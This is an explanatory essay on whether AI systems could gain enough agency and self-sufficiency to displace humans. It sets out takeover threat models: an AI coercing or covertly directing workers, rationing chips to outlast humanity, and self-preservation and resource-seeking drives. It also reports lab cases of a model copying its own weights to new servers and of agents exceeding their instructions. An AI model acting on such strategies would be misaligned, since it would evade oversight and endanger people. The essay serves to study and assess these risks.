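# Whether AI systems could become independent enough to displace humans, and how long it would take

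## Agency, autonomy and the meanings of displacement

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, thinks it more likely than not that within about ten years AI systems and their machinery could keep running, repairing and multiplying themselves if all humans died. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, thinks this is about fifty years away and may never happen.

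The two gave these estimates in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, and the estimates concern an extreme case. Machines might also displace humans by taking over paid work, or by taking over decisions that people can then no longer reverse. It is far from obvious that either would require machines that can manage without people. So two forecasters who give different dates for "AI displacing humans" may have different events in mind, which would require different degrees of independence from the machines.

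### From language model to agent

Today's leading AI systems are built with machine learning. Developers give a program a very large number of examples and a procedure for adjusting itself until its outputs fit them, rather than writing out the steps to follow as they would in ordinary software. These systems use a method called deep learning, in which data passes through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the procedure changes the weights when the model makes mistakes, and nobody codes the resulting patterns by hand.

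A large language model is a network of this kind that developers have trained to predict text. They then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs, such as computer code that works, and penalises others. The resulting model can write a good answer to a question, but it does nothing until somebody asks one.

Developers turn such a model into an agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal over several steps, by putting other software around it. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of AI coding tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, has access to tools and aims to complete a given goal. On each pass, the surrounding program combines its standing instructions, the task and a memory of what has happened so far into a text, which it feeds to the model. The model outputs a request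 to use a tool, such as opening a file or running a command. The program carries out the request, stores the result in memory and repeats the loop with the longer text. It stops when the model outputs a request to finish. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) prints a complete loop of this sort in 18 lines of code. The loop matters because it lets the model's output change something outside the model, and the changed state comes back as the next input.

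### Seven capacities

Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by representing a situation, planning, acting and learning from the result. It comes in degrees, and the most useful breakdown of it here is in *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026. The paper describes each agent by how much it has of seven capacities, rather than ranking agents on a single scale. A sponge larva has these capacities only to a low degree. It swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle, but it cannot plan. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room is also a modest agent. A grain of sand in a current is not an agent, even if it follows the same path as the larva.

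Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice and to fix the fault.

The first capacity is *representation*: detecting and representing features of the environment, of one's own state and of the actions available. Claude Code can open the shop's files, and its context holds the list of its tools and the record of what it has done. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes a built-in helper called Explore whose only job is to search through code. *Goal-directedness* means having or acquiring goals and directing resources at them. Here the programmer supplies the end goal, and the agent forms sub-goals, such as reproducing the double charge on a test account. Chai and Railton say that this division is typical of current systems. (Some critics hold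 that no machine has real goals, but the capacity as defined here concerns what the system does.)

*Expectation*, assigning expected values to the available actions, is harder to find. The basic loop doesn't assign values to the options, so any weighing happens inside the model or in its chain of thought, the intermediate text that newer models produce before they answer. Models can compare alternatives in that text, which is some evidence of expectation, though the written comparison may not determine the choice. *Decision-making*, selecting an action and starting it, occurs in each tool request. *Planning and self-monitoring*, carrying out a sequence of actions over time and checking on it, is also easy to find. Claude Code has one built-in helper for planning a design and another that runs tests on the finished work.

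Chai and Railton use *learning* to mean noticing that an outcome differs from what one expected and revising the expectation. The coding agent does this within a task. When the test still fails after the agent changes the payment code, the failure enters the context and alters the next attempt. The agent learns much less between tasks, because using a model does not ordinarily change its weights. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), another study of source code, found five coding agents that keep no memory from one session to the next. Claude Code does keep notes on a project for later sessions, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Notes are still a poor substitute for experience, and a new employee who could remember last week only by reading a diary would be at a disadvantage in most jobs.

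The last capacity is *autonomy*, the exercise of the other six without outside control. In Claude Code, this depends partly on settings. A user can require the program to ask before it takes certain actions, or can have a classifier, an automatic filter, review the actions instead. The model has the same abilities in both modes but works with less supervision in the second. Autonomy can be judged separately by how far a system can do without human direction, correction and upkeep. A coding agent in its freest mode needs little correction from minute to minute, but a programmer still chooses its task, and it depends completely on people for upkeep, such as powering the data centre and replacing failed chips.

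A system can also be autonomous without having much agency. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, give the example of factory robots, which run for long periods with no operator but do only what engineers have specified. They judge agency by whether a system can reach a goal without being told how, affects the world with no human in between, behaves as if pursuing an objective, and makes decisions that build on one another over a long time. A welding robot scores well on at most one or two of these four criteria. The distinction matters for displacement because the number of machines that run unattended is a poor guide to how many could handle a task nobody had prepared them for.

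In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on whether they measured what they claimed to measure and whether their results would carry over to real use. They judged the evidence for agency, which they take to include autonomy, complexity of goals and generality, "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. It covers only systems available up to the middle of 2025, so it is better read as a criticism of the experiments than as a description of today's agents.

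### Three ways of acquiring agency

People who ask whether AI could "autonomously acquire" agency may mean any of three things.

They may mean that developers train agency into a system. AI companies already do this routinely, and Chan and colleagues pointed in 2023 to strong economic and military incentives for it. The training can run with very little human input. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself, and Chai and Railton report that its developers found it played better as they removed human input. But although AlphaZero had freedom in how it learned, its developers had chosen the games and defined what counted as winning.

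Or they may mean that agency arises as a by-product of training for something else. Chan and colleagues mention algorithms built only to predict what users want. Depending on the training procedure, such an algorithm can come to shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them. People are then using a system that acts on them, although nobody set out to build one. Training can also produce goals that the trainers did not choose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate, but it had learned the wrong goal. This is a toy case, and it does not show that training produces more agency than the trainers chose.

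The remaining possibility is that a system extends its own abilities and resources by improving its own software, obtaining money or computing power, or copying itself to other machines. Uuk and colleagues summarise a general argument for expecting this. Resources and continued existence help with almost any objective, so a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to seek both. They found little direct evidence, with one study of autonomous replication supporting the possibility and another counting against it, and rated the matter "speculative". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a laboratory case in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what the experimenters had presented as its own code and weights to new servers. It also reports that models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computers. All of this evidence concerns models from 2025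 or earlier.

Strictly speaking, a system acquires abilities autonomously only if it extends itself. However, it can displace people without doing so. If a firm trains a system to do everything its accountants do, the accountants are out of work whether or not the system contributed to its own training.

### Three kinds of displacement

*Economic displacement* means that machines do the work and production no longer needs human labour. This is a much stronger condition than the figures in public debate usually measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, but a job counts as exposed if AI could do some of its tasks or help a person to do them. Full economic displacement would require that AI perform nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and that no new kinds of human work appear. Economists disagree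 about both. Even if it happened, people could remain firmly in charge, since they could own the machines, set their aims and switch them off.

*Loss of control* means that people survive but can no longer steer what happens to them, though definitions vary widely. Uuk and colleagues set a fairly low bar, counting it as loss of control when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible, and includes outcomes as bad as human extinction. It is better to treat extinction separately when comparing timelines, because a machine could escape human direction without being able to maintain itself, as it would have to do to outlive humanity.

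*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers two ways people could lose control. They may cede it passively, by handing over decisions under competitive pressure or out of trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. This requires little of the AI systems. A government could lose control of its own budget through software that has no goals. AI systems may also actively undermine control, which would require them to evade oversight, carry out long plans and thwart the people trying to stop them. Even systems that could do this might still depend on people to run the power stations.

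*Physical replacement* means that machines persist and multiply with no living humans. It is the only kind of displacement that by definition requires what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, defines this as a set of AI systems, together with the physical infrastructure they depend on, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first, they would have to repair and replace the power supply, buildings and chips as these wore out. They could add copies for a while by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would need more hardware, which means mining quartz, making silicon wafers, etching chips and building power plants, presumably with robots. Over a longer period, they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and prepare for dangers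 such as geomagnetic storms.

The definition applies to a whole population of deployed machines, so one very clever model would not meet it. If AI systems had every necessary skill but people still built and maintained the power plants, the grid might fail without them before the systems could build the robots they needed. Cotra regards this dependence on deployment as an advantage of her definition, because she expects companies to automate their own production quickly once they can. She also separates self-sufficiency from takeover. AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves, but they might well seize power earlier and have people continue to do the physical work.

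### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three milestones on the way from an economy that machines cannot run at all to one where people only get in the way. For any sector, *h* is the share of output that would disappear if no human could work in it, and *m* is the share that would disappear if the machines were removed instead. A sector reaches *adequacy* when *h* first drops below 100%, meaning that machines alone can produce at least some output. It reaches *parity* when *m* exceeds *h*, so that losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people. It reaches *supremacy* when *h* turns negative, meaning that output would rise if the people left.

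Farming is her example of a sector that has not reached even adequacy. If farmers had to give up their machines and work like medieval peasants, she reckons, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. If the farmers themselves vanished, the machines would stand idle and yields would fall by 100%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines are complements, each making the other productive. So *m* can rise almost to its limit while *h* stays the same. A highly mechanised sector can therefore fall short of adequacy, and measuring how much machines contribute to a sector does not show how close they are to running it.

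At the other extreme, computers playing chess alone now win far more games per dollar than teams of a human and a computer. The team can still draw against a computer if the human defers to the machine partner on every move, but then the human only adds expense.

Cotra thinks that AI research and AI production will set the pace for other sectors. By production she means the whole chain of chips, factories and power plants. Adequacy may be hard to notice in research, because no company would hand its laboratory over to machines that could only just cope. In production, adequacy would not guarantee self-sufficiency, because the machines might make some replacement parts but not fast enough to keep up with wear.

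Each kind of displacement, then, raises a different question about autonomy.

| Kind of displacement | Question about autonomy |
|---|---|
| Economic displacement | Can machines do practically all paid work, including the awkward remainder of each job, without people to direct and correct them, and do it more cheaply? |
| Loss of control | How much must AI systems be able to do without human approval before people can no longer take decisions back, and do the systems need goals of their own for this? |
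| Physical replacement | Can machines provide all of their own upkeep and build their own successors, faster than they wear out, with nobody left to help? |

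## Whether a trained system can have goals of its own

Claude Code got its goal from the programmer who asked it to fix the double charge. Some biologists and philosophers think machines will always get their goals from people, because only living things can have goals of their own. If they are right, this matters most for physical replacement, because no people would be left to give the machines goals.

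### Organisms and algorithms

Johannes Jaeger, of the University of Vienna, sets out this view in detail in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023). He compares living cells with computer programs and finds three differences, which he thinks make it extremely unlikely that today's methods will produce a true agent.

Organisms manufacture themselves. A cell makes proteins, fats and nucleic acids out of what it takes in. These molecules fold and fit together properly only in the cell's regulated interior, which the cell maintains by moving substances across a membrane built from the same molecules. These processes depend on one another, and together they keep the cell going. Biologists call this autopoiesis, and Jaeger thinks it is where goals come from. In his view, a cell's first goal is to go on existing, which nobody told it to do, and it swims toward food to meet that goal.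 A program gets its instructions, data and measure of success from people. Jaeger grants that programs can have purposes, contain models of the world and even select among tasks without direct human involvement, but he holds that they always act on behalf of somebody else.

The second difference is embodiment. Engineers separate software from hardware so that the same computer can run any program, but a cell has no such separation. Its DNA encodes enzymes, but enzymes also read the DNA, and no gene specifies how a protein folds into its shape. It is as if a program had to build its own processor while running on it. Jaeger accepts that computers can simulate self-producing systems, but a simulated enzyme doesn't build any hardware. He thinks putting the software into a robot doesn't help either, because people still have to provide the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to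 the program.

Jaeger's third difference uses a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a "small world", such as chess, every problem has a defined starting state, a target and a limited set of possible moves. Organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading, and they have to work out what the problem is before they can solve it. Jaeger thinks no algorithm can do this in general. It would have to search for the relevant features of a situation, but a search needs a defined space, and defining that space already requires knowing what is relevant. Even a bacterium avoids this difficulty, because it has evolved ways to tell nutrients from toxins.

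The biologists Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, add an argument from the precariousness of life. An organism has to find food, avoid becoming food and constantly rebuild its own substance, so its actions can succeed or fail for the organism itself. If a chess program loses, only people mind. Soto and Sonnenschein ask who would judge whether an AI system's actions had succeeded, the system or its creator, and conclude that any agency a machine seems to have belongs to its makers. (They still expect that AI might have "nefarious consequences", but they hold its designers and users wholly responsible for these.)

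### The premise that matters

Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A system has goals of its own only if they arise from its own organisation and not from somebody else's instructions.
2. Goals arise in this way only in a system that manufactures itself and must act to stay in existence.
3. A program on a digital computer does not manufacture itself. People provide its hardware, its data and its measure of success.
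4. So no such program has goals of its own.
5. Only a system with goals of its own can tell what is relevant in a large world.
6. So no such program can act competently in the large world without people.

Even theorists who start from biology disagree about Premise 2. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) also tie agency to self-maintenance, but they treat the origin of a system's purposes as one of several diagnostics. They do not think it separates every organism from every possible machine.

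Premise 5 matters most for displacement, though, because someone could accept steps 1 to 4 and still expect machines to take every job, using goals borrowed from their owners. Only premise 5 connects the claim about whose goals the machines have to a prediction about what they will be unable to do.

The regress about relevance does not establish this premise. The bacterium never defined a search space, but it inherited a filter that works because natural selection removed bacteria that responded to the wrong chemicals. Training also gives a system a filter that nobody wrote down, by strengthening whatever connections led to better outputs. That filter could work equally well even if, as Jaeger could answer, food matters to the bacterium and nothing matters to the program, since this is again a point about whose goal it is. Training might still fail to produce filters good enough for messy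 work. Jaeger saw very little progress on such problems in seventy years of research, but he made that judgement before today's agents existed, and experiments can test it.

### Goals from outside

The functional reply to Jaeger judges whether a system has goals by what it does. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow gave an account of goal-directedness that applies to both machines and animals. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains that, on this account, a system is goal-directed if it can sense a gap between its current state and a target state and act to reduce the gap. Chai and Railton similarly call their seven capacities a "functional kind" because a system that combines them can pursue a goal over time and through changing circumstances, whatever it is made of. The system need not have a stake in the goal, just as a mercenary can win a battle without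 having a stake in the war. Chai and Railton also see no reason in principle why people must supply the goals.

López-Díaz and Gershenson think definitions of this sort are too broad, since a thermostat also restores a preferred state. That is a fair objection to a theory of agency, but it is weaker in a discussion of displacement, because thermostats did replace people who adjusted boilers by hand.

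As a reply to Jaeger's account of agency, the functional view addresses a different question. That question is the right one for economic displacement and passive loss of control, because neither requires machines to have goals of their own.

Active loss of control is less simple, because the system would have to pursue something that people do not want. But a goal can come from outside the system without anyone having intended it, as it did for the agent that kept running to the coin's old position. Jaeger's division between intrinsic and imposed goals has no obvious place for this kind of case, which is the one that most worries people who study loss of control.

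Current models seem to be poor at choosing goals when asked to. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose their own goals in an experiment from cognitive science. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either found one solution and kept using it or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. This gives Jaeger's view some support, though the experiment tested models from 2025 on a single artificial task. The result is also more relevant to whether machines could set the direction of a laboratory or a company than to whether they could carry out an assignment.

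### If machines manufactured themselves

To replace humans physically, machines would need the mutual dependence that Jaeger says they lack. Their mining, chipmaking and power supply would rely on one another, much as the processes in a cell do. Premise 3 would then be false of the whole population, even if no single robot could rebuild itself. The population would also be precarious in Soto and Sonnenschein's sense, because it would cease to exist if it neglected its power stations. By the biologists' test, it would have a fair claim to goals of its own. That claim would hold even though people had set its first goals, since organisms inherit theirs too.

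Jaeger could still appeal to embodiment, because the machines would probably run software that they could copy from one computer to another, which no cell does. However, a distinction between instructions and hardware doesn't rule out self-manufacture. According to López-Díaz and Gershenson, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a system which can go on building new kinds of things needs a plan that is separate from the parts that read it.

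Jaeger also says that, in practice, an algorithm that generated its own hardware would need an architecture capable of intrinsic goals, a form of computing without a strict division between software and hardware, and much more adaptable materials than anyone has now. A machine that grows as an organism does would have to meet these conditions, but robots running a chip factory would not, since they could build new hardware from ordinary materials. This leaves Jaeger's doubt about whether anyone can build a population of machines that maintains itself, and evidence from engineering bears on that more directly than the theory of life does. Whether anything would matter to such machines is important morally, but they could persist either way.

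### How training produces the pursuit of goals

The people who wrote a language model's training text were often trying to achieve something. A discussion on a programming forum, for example, may begin with a fault and go through several wrong guesses before somebody finds the cause. A model can predict the next message better if it infers what the writer wants and which steps would help. So it learns to imitate the pursuit of almost any goal that people write about. But it has no preference for success, and it will predict failure where failure is likely. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model at this stage of training is not an optimiser, and that developers have to train it to act as one.

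They do this with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as repairing code until it passes a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, each may contain dozens of actions, and the program scores only the outcome. In the simplest version, the training procedure makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in the other attempts less likely.

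Suppose a model makes 60 attempts to repair a fault and begins 20 of them by reproducing the fault. Ten of those 20 succeed, but only 5 of the other 40 do. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score is 0.25. Measured against that average, each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The 20 attempts that began by reproducing the fault therefore total 10 × 0.75 − 10 × 0.25 = +5, and the other 40 total 5 × 0.75 − 35 × 0.25 = −5. Training on these scores makes the model more likely to reproduce faults first, although only the success of the repair was scored.

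Across many different tasks, this procedure favours habits that help with most of them, such as dividing up a job, checking results and finding ways round obstacles. The model can then apply these habits to a new goal in its instructions. But the score does not show which goal the model has learned. A model that aims to write working code and a model that aims to pass the tests will get the same score until the tests miss a fault. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also points out that good behaviour is weaker evidence of good aims in a more capable system, because a system with the wrong objective may find it useful to behave well.

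Developers train models in this way because customers want the result. If a system only answers questions, somebody still has to decide how to pursue the objective and ask for each piece of work. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), a critique of the argument that AI threatens human existence, describes goal-directedness as the automation of this higher-level work. Selling a product or winning a lawsuit requires a lot of it, because somebody must predict where each option would lead, choose one, and choose again when the prediction turns out wrong. A planner will usually do this better if it understands its wider situation, including who controls the money and the permissions. Unfortunately, the same understanding would also let it work out what it could do with more power.

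Companies might avoid building such planners by dividing the work among specialised programs. That would probably reduce the danger, and may be enough for many tasks. But several programs can plan together even if none can alone, and having people approve every step between them holds up the work more as the programs get faster.

### Instrumental goals

A system that pursues one goal may have reason to pursue others that nobody gave it. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, acquire resources, and protect themselves from harm and their goals from modification, unless their designers took explicit measures against this. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced the argument to the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play when it is off, so it should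 try to stay on.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues for two claims about the goals of intelligent agents. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so a very intelligent machine need not have humane aims. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that certain intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The aims he lists are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

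In the case of self-preservation, the argument assumes that being shut down would reduce an agent's chance of reaching its goal by more than resisting would. Otherwise, the agent has no reason to resist. Shutdown could greatly reduce that chance for an agent that wants ever more digits of pi and has nobody to carry on the work. It would not reduce the chance at all if a replacement would do the job equally well. Bostrom himself notes that software agents may not need to care about the survival of any particular copy.

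Jaeger may be right that a program has no innate urge to stay alive, but the instrumental argument doesn't assume one. Survival can be a means to a goal that people gave the agent, so the argument matters for loss of control even if all of a machine's goals come from people.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from a project at Utrecht University, makes an objection similar to Jaeger's point about small worlds. A chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers gave it, so the program cannot start looking for ways to win outside the game. This is true of a chess program, but a coding agent can run commands on a computer, and its permissions may let it copy files or stop other programs. Each tool that developers add brings more of the world into the agent's search space.

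### How much goal-directedness is useful

Grace doubts that the most useful agents would be the kind this argument describes. The argument applies most clearly to a *utility maximiser*, which always does whatever maximises a particular measure of outcomes, given its beliefs. No physical system can carry out the necessary calculations, so Grace calls all real agents, including people, pseudo-agents. A *weak pseudo-agent* makes some outcome much more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about or trying to become more consistent. She imagines a machine that reliably tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules, none of which would lead it to think about improving itself.

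Buyers might well prefer such less ambitious machines if a maximiser does alarming things whenever its user specifies the goal slightly wrongly. Grace observes that employers would often choose staff who predictably follow rules over staff who try to advance the company in unforeseen ways. She concedes that the market would probably still produce more agency than is good for society, since some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. Some agents in use have exceeded their instructions, so a buyer who wants a rule-follower may not get one.

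Another argument for expecting maximisers is that an agent loses out by being inconsistent and so has a reason to correct itself. Grace shows that correction may not work. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular.

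Hägele and colleagues provide some experimental support for Grace. They gave models each question or task at least 30 times, as a rule, and divided the errors into *bias*, being wrong in the same way each time, and *variance*, the scatter between attempts:

error = bias² + variance

A system that competently pursued the wrong goal would err mostly in consistent ways, so its errors would come mainly from bias rather than variance. *Error-incoherence* is the share of total error that comes from variance. On science questions and coding tasks, this share rose in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. It was also higher in longer attempts at the same question than in shorter ones. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones, though this trend was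 noisy.

As the researchers say, these failures look more like industrial accidents than plots. But error-incoherence measures how much of a model's error is random, not how often it errs. An agent that does the right thing in 98 of 100 attempts and something random in the other two has an error-incoherence close to 1, and it could still replace an employee. The models also date from 2025, and developers can work on consistency. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites evidence that larger models have more consistent preferences, and describes training that rewards a model for behaving the same way when prompts differ only in an irrelevant cue. Models still drift from their assigned personas over long sessions, however.

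If Grace's objection succeeds, it counts against some kinds of displacement much more than others. She imagines a world in which AI systems trade shares, make films and try to maximise Walmart's profits without aiming to control everything. Economic displacement could still be almost complete there, and people could gradually cede control to systems that never sought it. Active loss of control requires agents that look for new means and keep to a plan for a long time. They might not need to be maximisers, because Grace also says that humans, who are only pseudo-agents, are enough like maximisers to be alarming. The usual argument for catastrophe needs estimates of how much goal-directedness would be dangerous and how strongly training and competition push toward it. Grace's criticism is hard to answer on this point because nobody has measured either.

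### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and others hold that a drive to dominate does not follow from intelligence. On this view, people seek power because they descend from social animals that competed for food, mates and rank, and a machine without that history would have no such desire unless somebody put it there. Bostrom accepts much of this, and says that an artificial mind need not care at all about survival, rivals or reputation for their own sake. He replies with the instrumental argument that an agent with no interest in power for its own sake might still seek it as a means to other goals.

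Whether the reply holds depends on the agent's goal and circumstances. Grace points out that someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game should not spend the time accumulating resources. Many tasks people give AI agents also have an end, although keeping a company profitable does not. An agent that expected to lose a struggle with people would also do better to cooperate, but Bostrom fears that it would stop cooperating once it no longer expected to lose. Language models pose a further difficulty for LeCun's view. They begin by imitating human writing, which describes many people who want power, so a model could learn to act ambitiously without having evolved ambition.

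## Whether displacement requires machines that can do without people

An AI system that killed every human tomorrow would probably not outlast them for long, because it would have killed the people who kept it running. Both sides could therefore lose a conflict between humans and AI. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, makes this argument in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second.

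Even if that is right, it does not follow that people will stay in charge until machines can manage without them.

### Murder as suicide

Data centres get their electricity from a grid, and people run the power plants that supply it. Many parts of this system break, and people make the replacements. The chips that run AI models last about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts, and come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each step depends on a few organisations in different parts of the world. Their engineers learned much of the work by apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

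An AI might work out how to do all this after everyone had died, but its survival would depend on skills it had never tested. Better robots would reduce that risk but not remove it, just as having capable hands doesn't make a new trade easy for most people to learn.

An AI could practise doing without people before it tried to displace them. AI Impacts thinks people would notice this far more easily than they would notice an AI lying about its aims, since it is hard to make chips or maintain a power grid in secret. But noticing the practice helps only if it looks suspicious. If companies automate production as quickly as Cotra expects, the AI's owners will provide the practice themselves and see it as progress.

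An AI could also force or persuade skilled people to keep working until it had learned what they know. AI Impacts objects that the AI would need all the relevant people, who are scattered around the world, and that winning them over is much harder than winning over a small, chosen group. This is a good objection if the AI needs them to support its cause, but power station operators and chip engineers already work for wages without having to agree on much else, and they might never learn that an AI was giving the orders.

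Finally, the AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts accepts that its argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals, but an AI without such goals would have less reason to seize resources and kill everyone. Still, some people commit murder-suicide, and AI Impacts does not rule out that an AI might do something similar.

A commenter on the post agreed that an AI would need living humans for more than zero days, but complained that its author didn't try to think like an AI that wants to solve these problems, and so missed obvious partial solutions. Rationing chips would be one. Suppose the AI could manage on a tenth of the world's chips and stored the rest. If it used them in ten batches and each batch lasted five years, it would have fifty years to learn to make more. This assumes that stored chips don't deteriorate, and it does nothing for the power grid, which would fail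 much sooner. But several such measures together might greatly reduce the preparation an AI needed.

The argument therefore shows that an AI with long-term goals has a strong reason to wait, but not how long it would wait. It also concerns only what such an AI would choose. People could still die out through an accident or other people's misuse of AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that misuse can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. They add that any argument for extinction must explain why nobody survives when people are so widely dispersed. Extinction that left no machines in humanity's place would not be physical replacement.

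People could also lose control to an AI that still depends on them. An AI that needs people alive has a reason not to kill them, but it has no reason to let them make the decisions. Cotra points out that it could hold power while they kept doing the physical work. In her post on Planned Obsolescence, she adds that it could use manipulation or coercion, perhaps in secret, to get the infrastructure it needs to become self-sufficient.

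### How many people the machines need

Cotra would like somebody to map the whole AI supply chain and work out how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems. In Cotra and Lee's interview, she guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the current AI population, and she thinks the number is important for judging the risk of a takeover. An AI that needed tens of millions of people would depend on much of the ordinary economy continuing, while one that needed a few hundred or a few thousand could get by with a small group of people who had changed sides or whom it had coerced.

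The people an AI relied on would not all have to be experts. Cotra asked Lee to imagine an AI population that relied on a thousand humans doing unskilled physical work, with cameras on their heads and earpieces through which the AI told them what to do. Lee agreed that an AI could in theory run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. So even on his slow timeline, the physical means for this kind of loss of control could exist long before robots could replace people in physical work.

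Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people would still be needed. Cotra imagined millions of robots and perhaps only thousands of humans doing the remaining odd jobs, as in the most automated factories today. Lee did not find this plausible, citing mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables, and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. He argued that robots may do 99% of such a task, but a person has to be there for the other 1%. If the supply chain needs something from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be at that mine. Lee first suggested tens of millions of people, then said he did not know whether it was millions or hundreds of millions.

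Both could be right about the amount of work. Suppose machines run 100,000 sites, and each site needs a human 1% of the time, at unpredictable times. On average, only 1,000 people would be working at any moment, but every site would need someone on hand. That would take 100,000 people at a time, and several times as many in total if they worked in shifts. The sites would need fewer people if repairs could wait for someone to travel, or if a few spare robots at each site could keep it running.

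It also falls if the AI population needs less. Lee was thinking of a modern civilisation with all its products, and an AI that had taken power might stop making most of them. But Clara Collier, who conducted the interview, pointed out that the industries that support AI are hard to separate from the rest of the economy, because chips and power plants need mines, transport and thousands of components.

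Many delivery drivers already take instructions from an app because it pays, although Lee hoped that people would not tolerate taking orders through an earpiece. Workers can accept such instructions without accepting that an AI should govern the country. So an AI may need the labour of far more people than would have to support it knowingly. Tens of millions of workers could shut the machines down by stopping work together, but only if they knew what was happening and could organise.

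### Gradual disempowerment

People might also hand over control without any AI trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people steer the economy, culture and the state both explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems cannot function without human participation. For example, a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and fairly content, whether or not its leaders are kind. Both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces human labour and thought.

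In the economy, the process begins with ordinary competition. A freight company might replace its dispatchers with AI because a rival has done so and cut its prices. It might then let the AI set prices and choose suppliers, since a company that waits for a manager's approval loses contracts. Each step makes commercial sense, but the dispatchers and managers lose their wages, and with them most of their influence as customers. Once this has happened across the economy, businesses have less reason to produce what former workers want, and few people still have jobs deciding what to produce.

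The argument about culture is less familiar. Until now, beliefs that left their followers unable to work or survive have tended to die out, because the groups that held them did badly. If the economy doesn't need human workers, beliefs that are bad for people can spread without holding those groups back. AI systems would also produce much of what people read and watch, some of it designed to exploit psychological weaknesses.

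Politicians might keep their formal powers but rely on AI to recommend, draft and carry out laws. Officials might come to see human decisions as slow or even as a security risk. The state would also need its citizens less, since it could tax companies run by AI and use machines for policing and defence. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to rentier states, which live off natural resources such as oil and so do not have to bargain with taxpayers.

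These changes would reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can pay for lobbying and for media that favour it. A public that sees human judgement as backward is then less likely to vote for limits, and a state that fears falling behind its rivals pushes companies to automate faster. At first, people might suffer only *relative disempowerment*, in which they have a smaller share of influence but may be richer than before. *Absolute disempowerment* would come later, if they could no longer get what they need to live.

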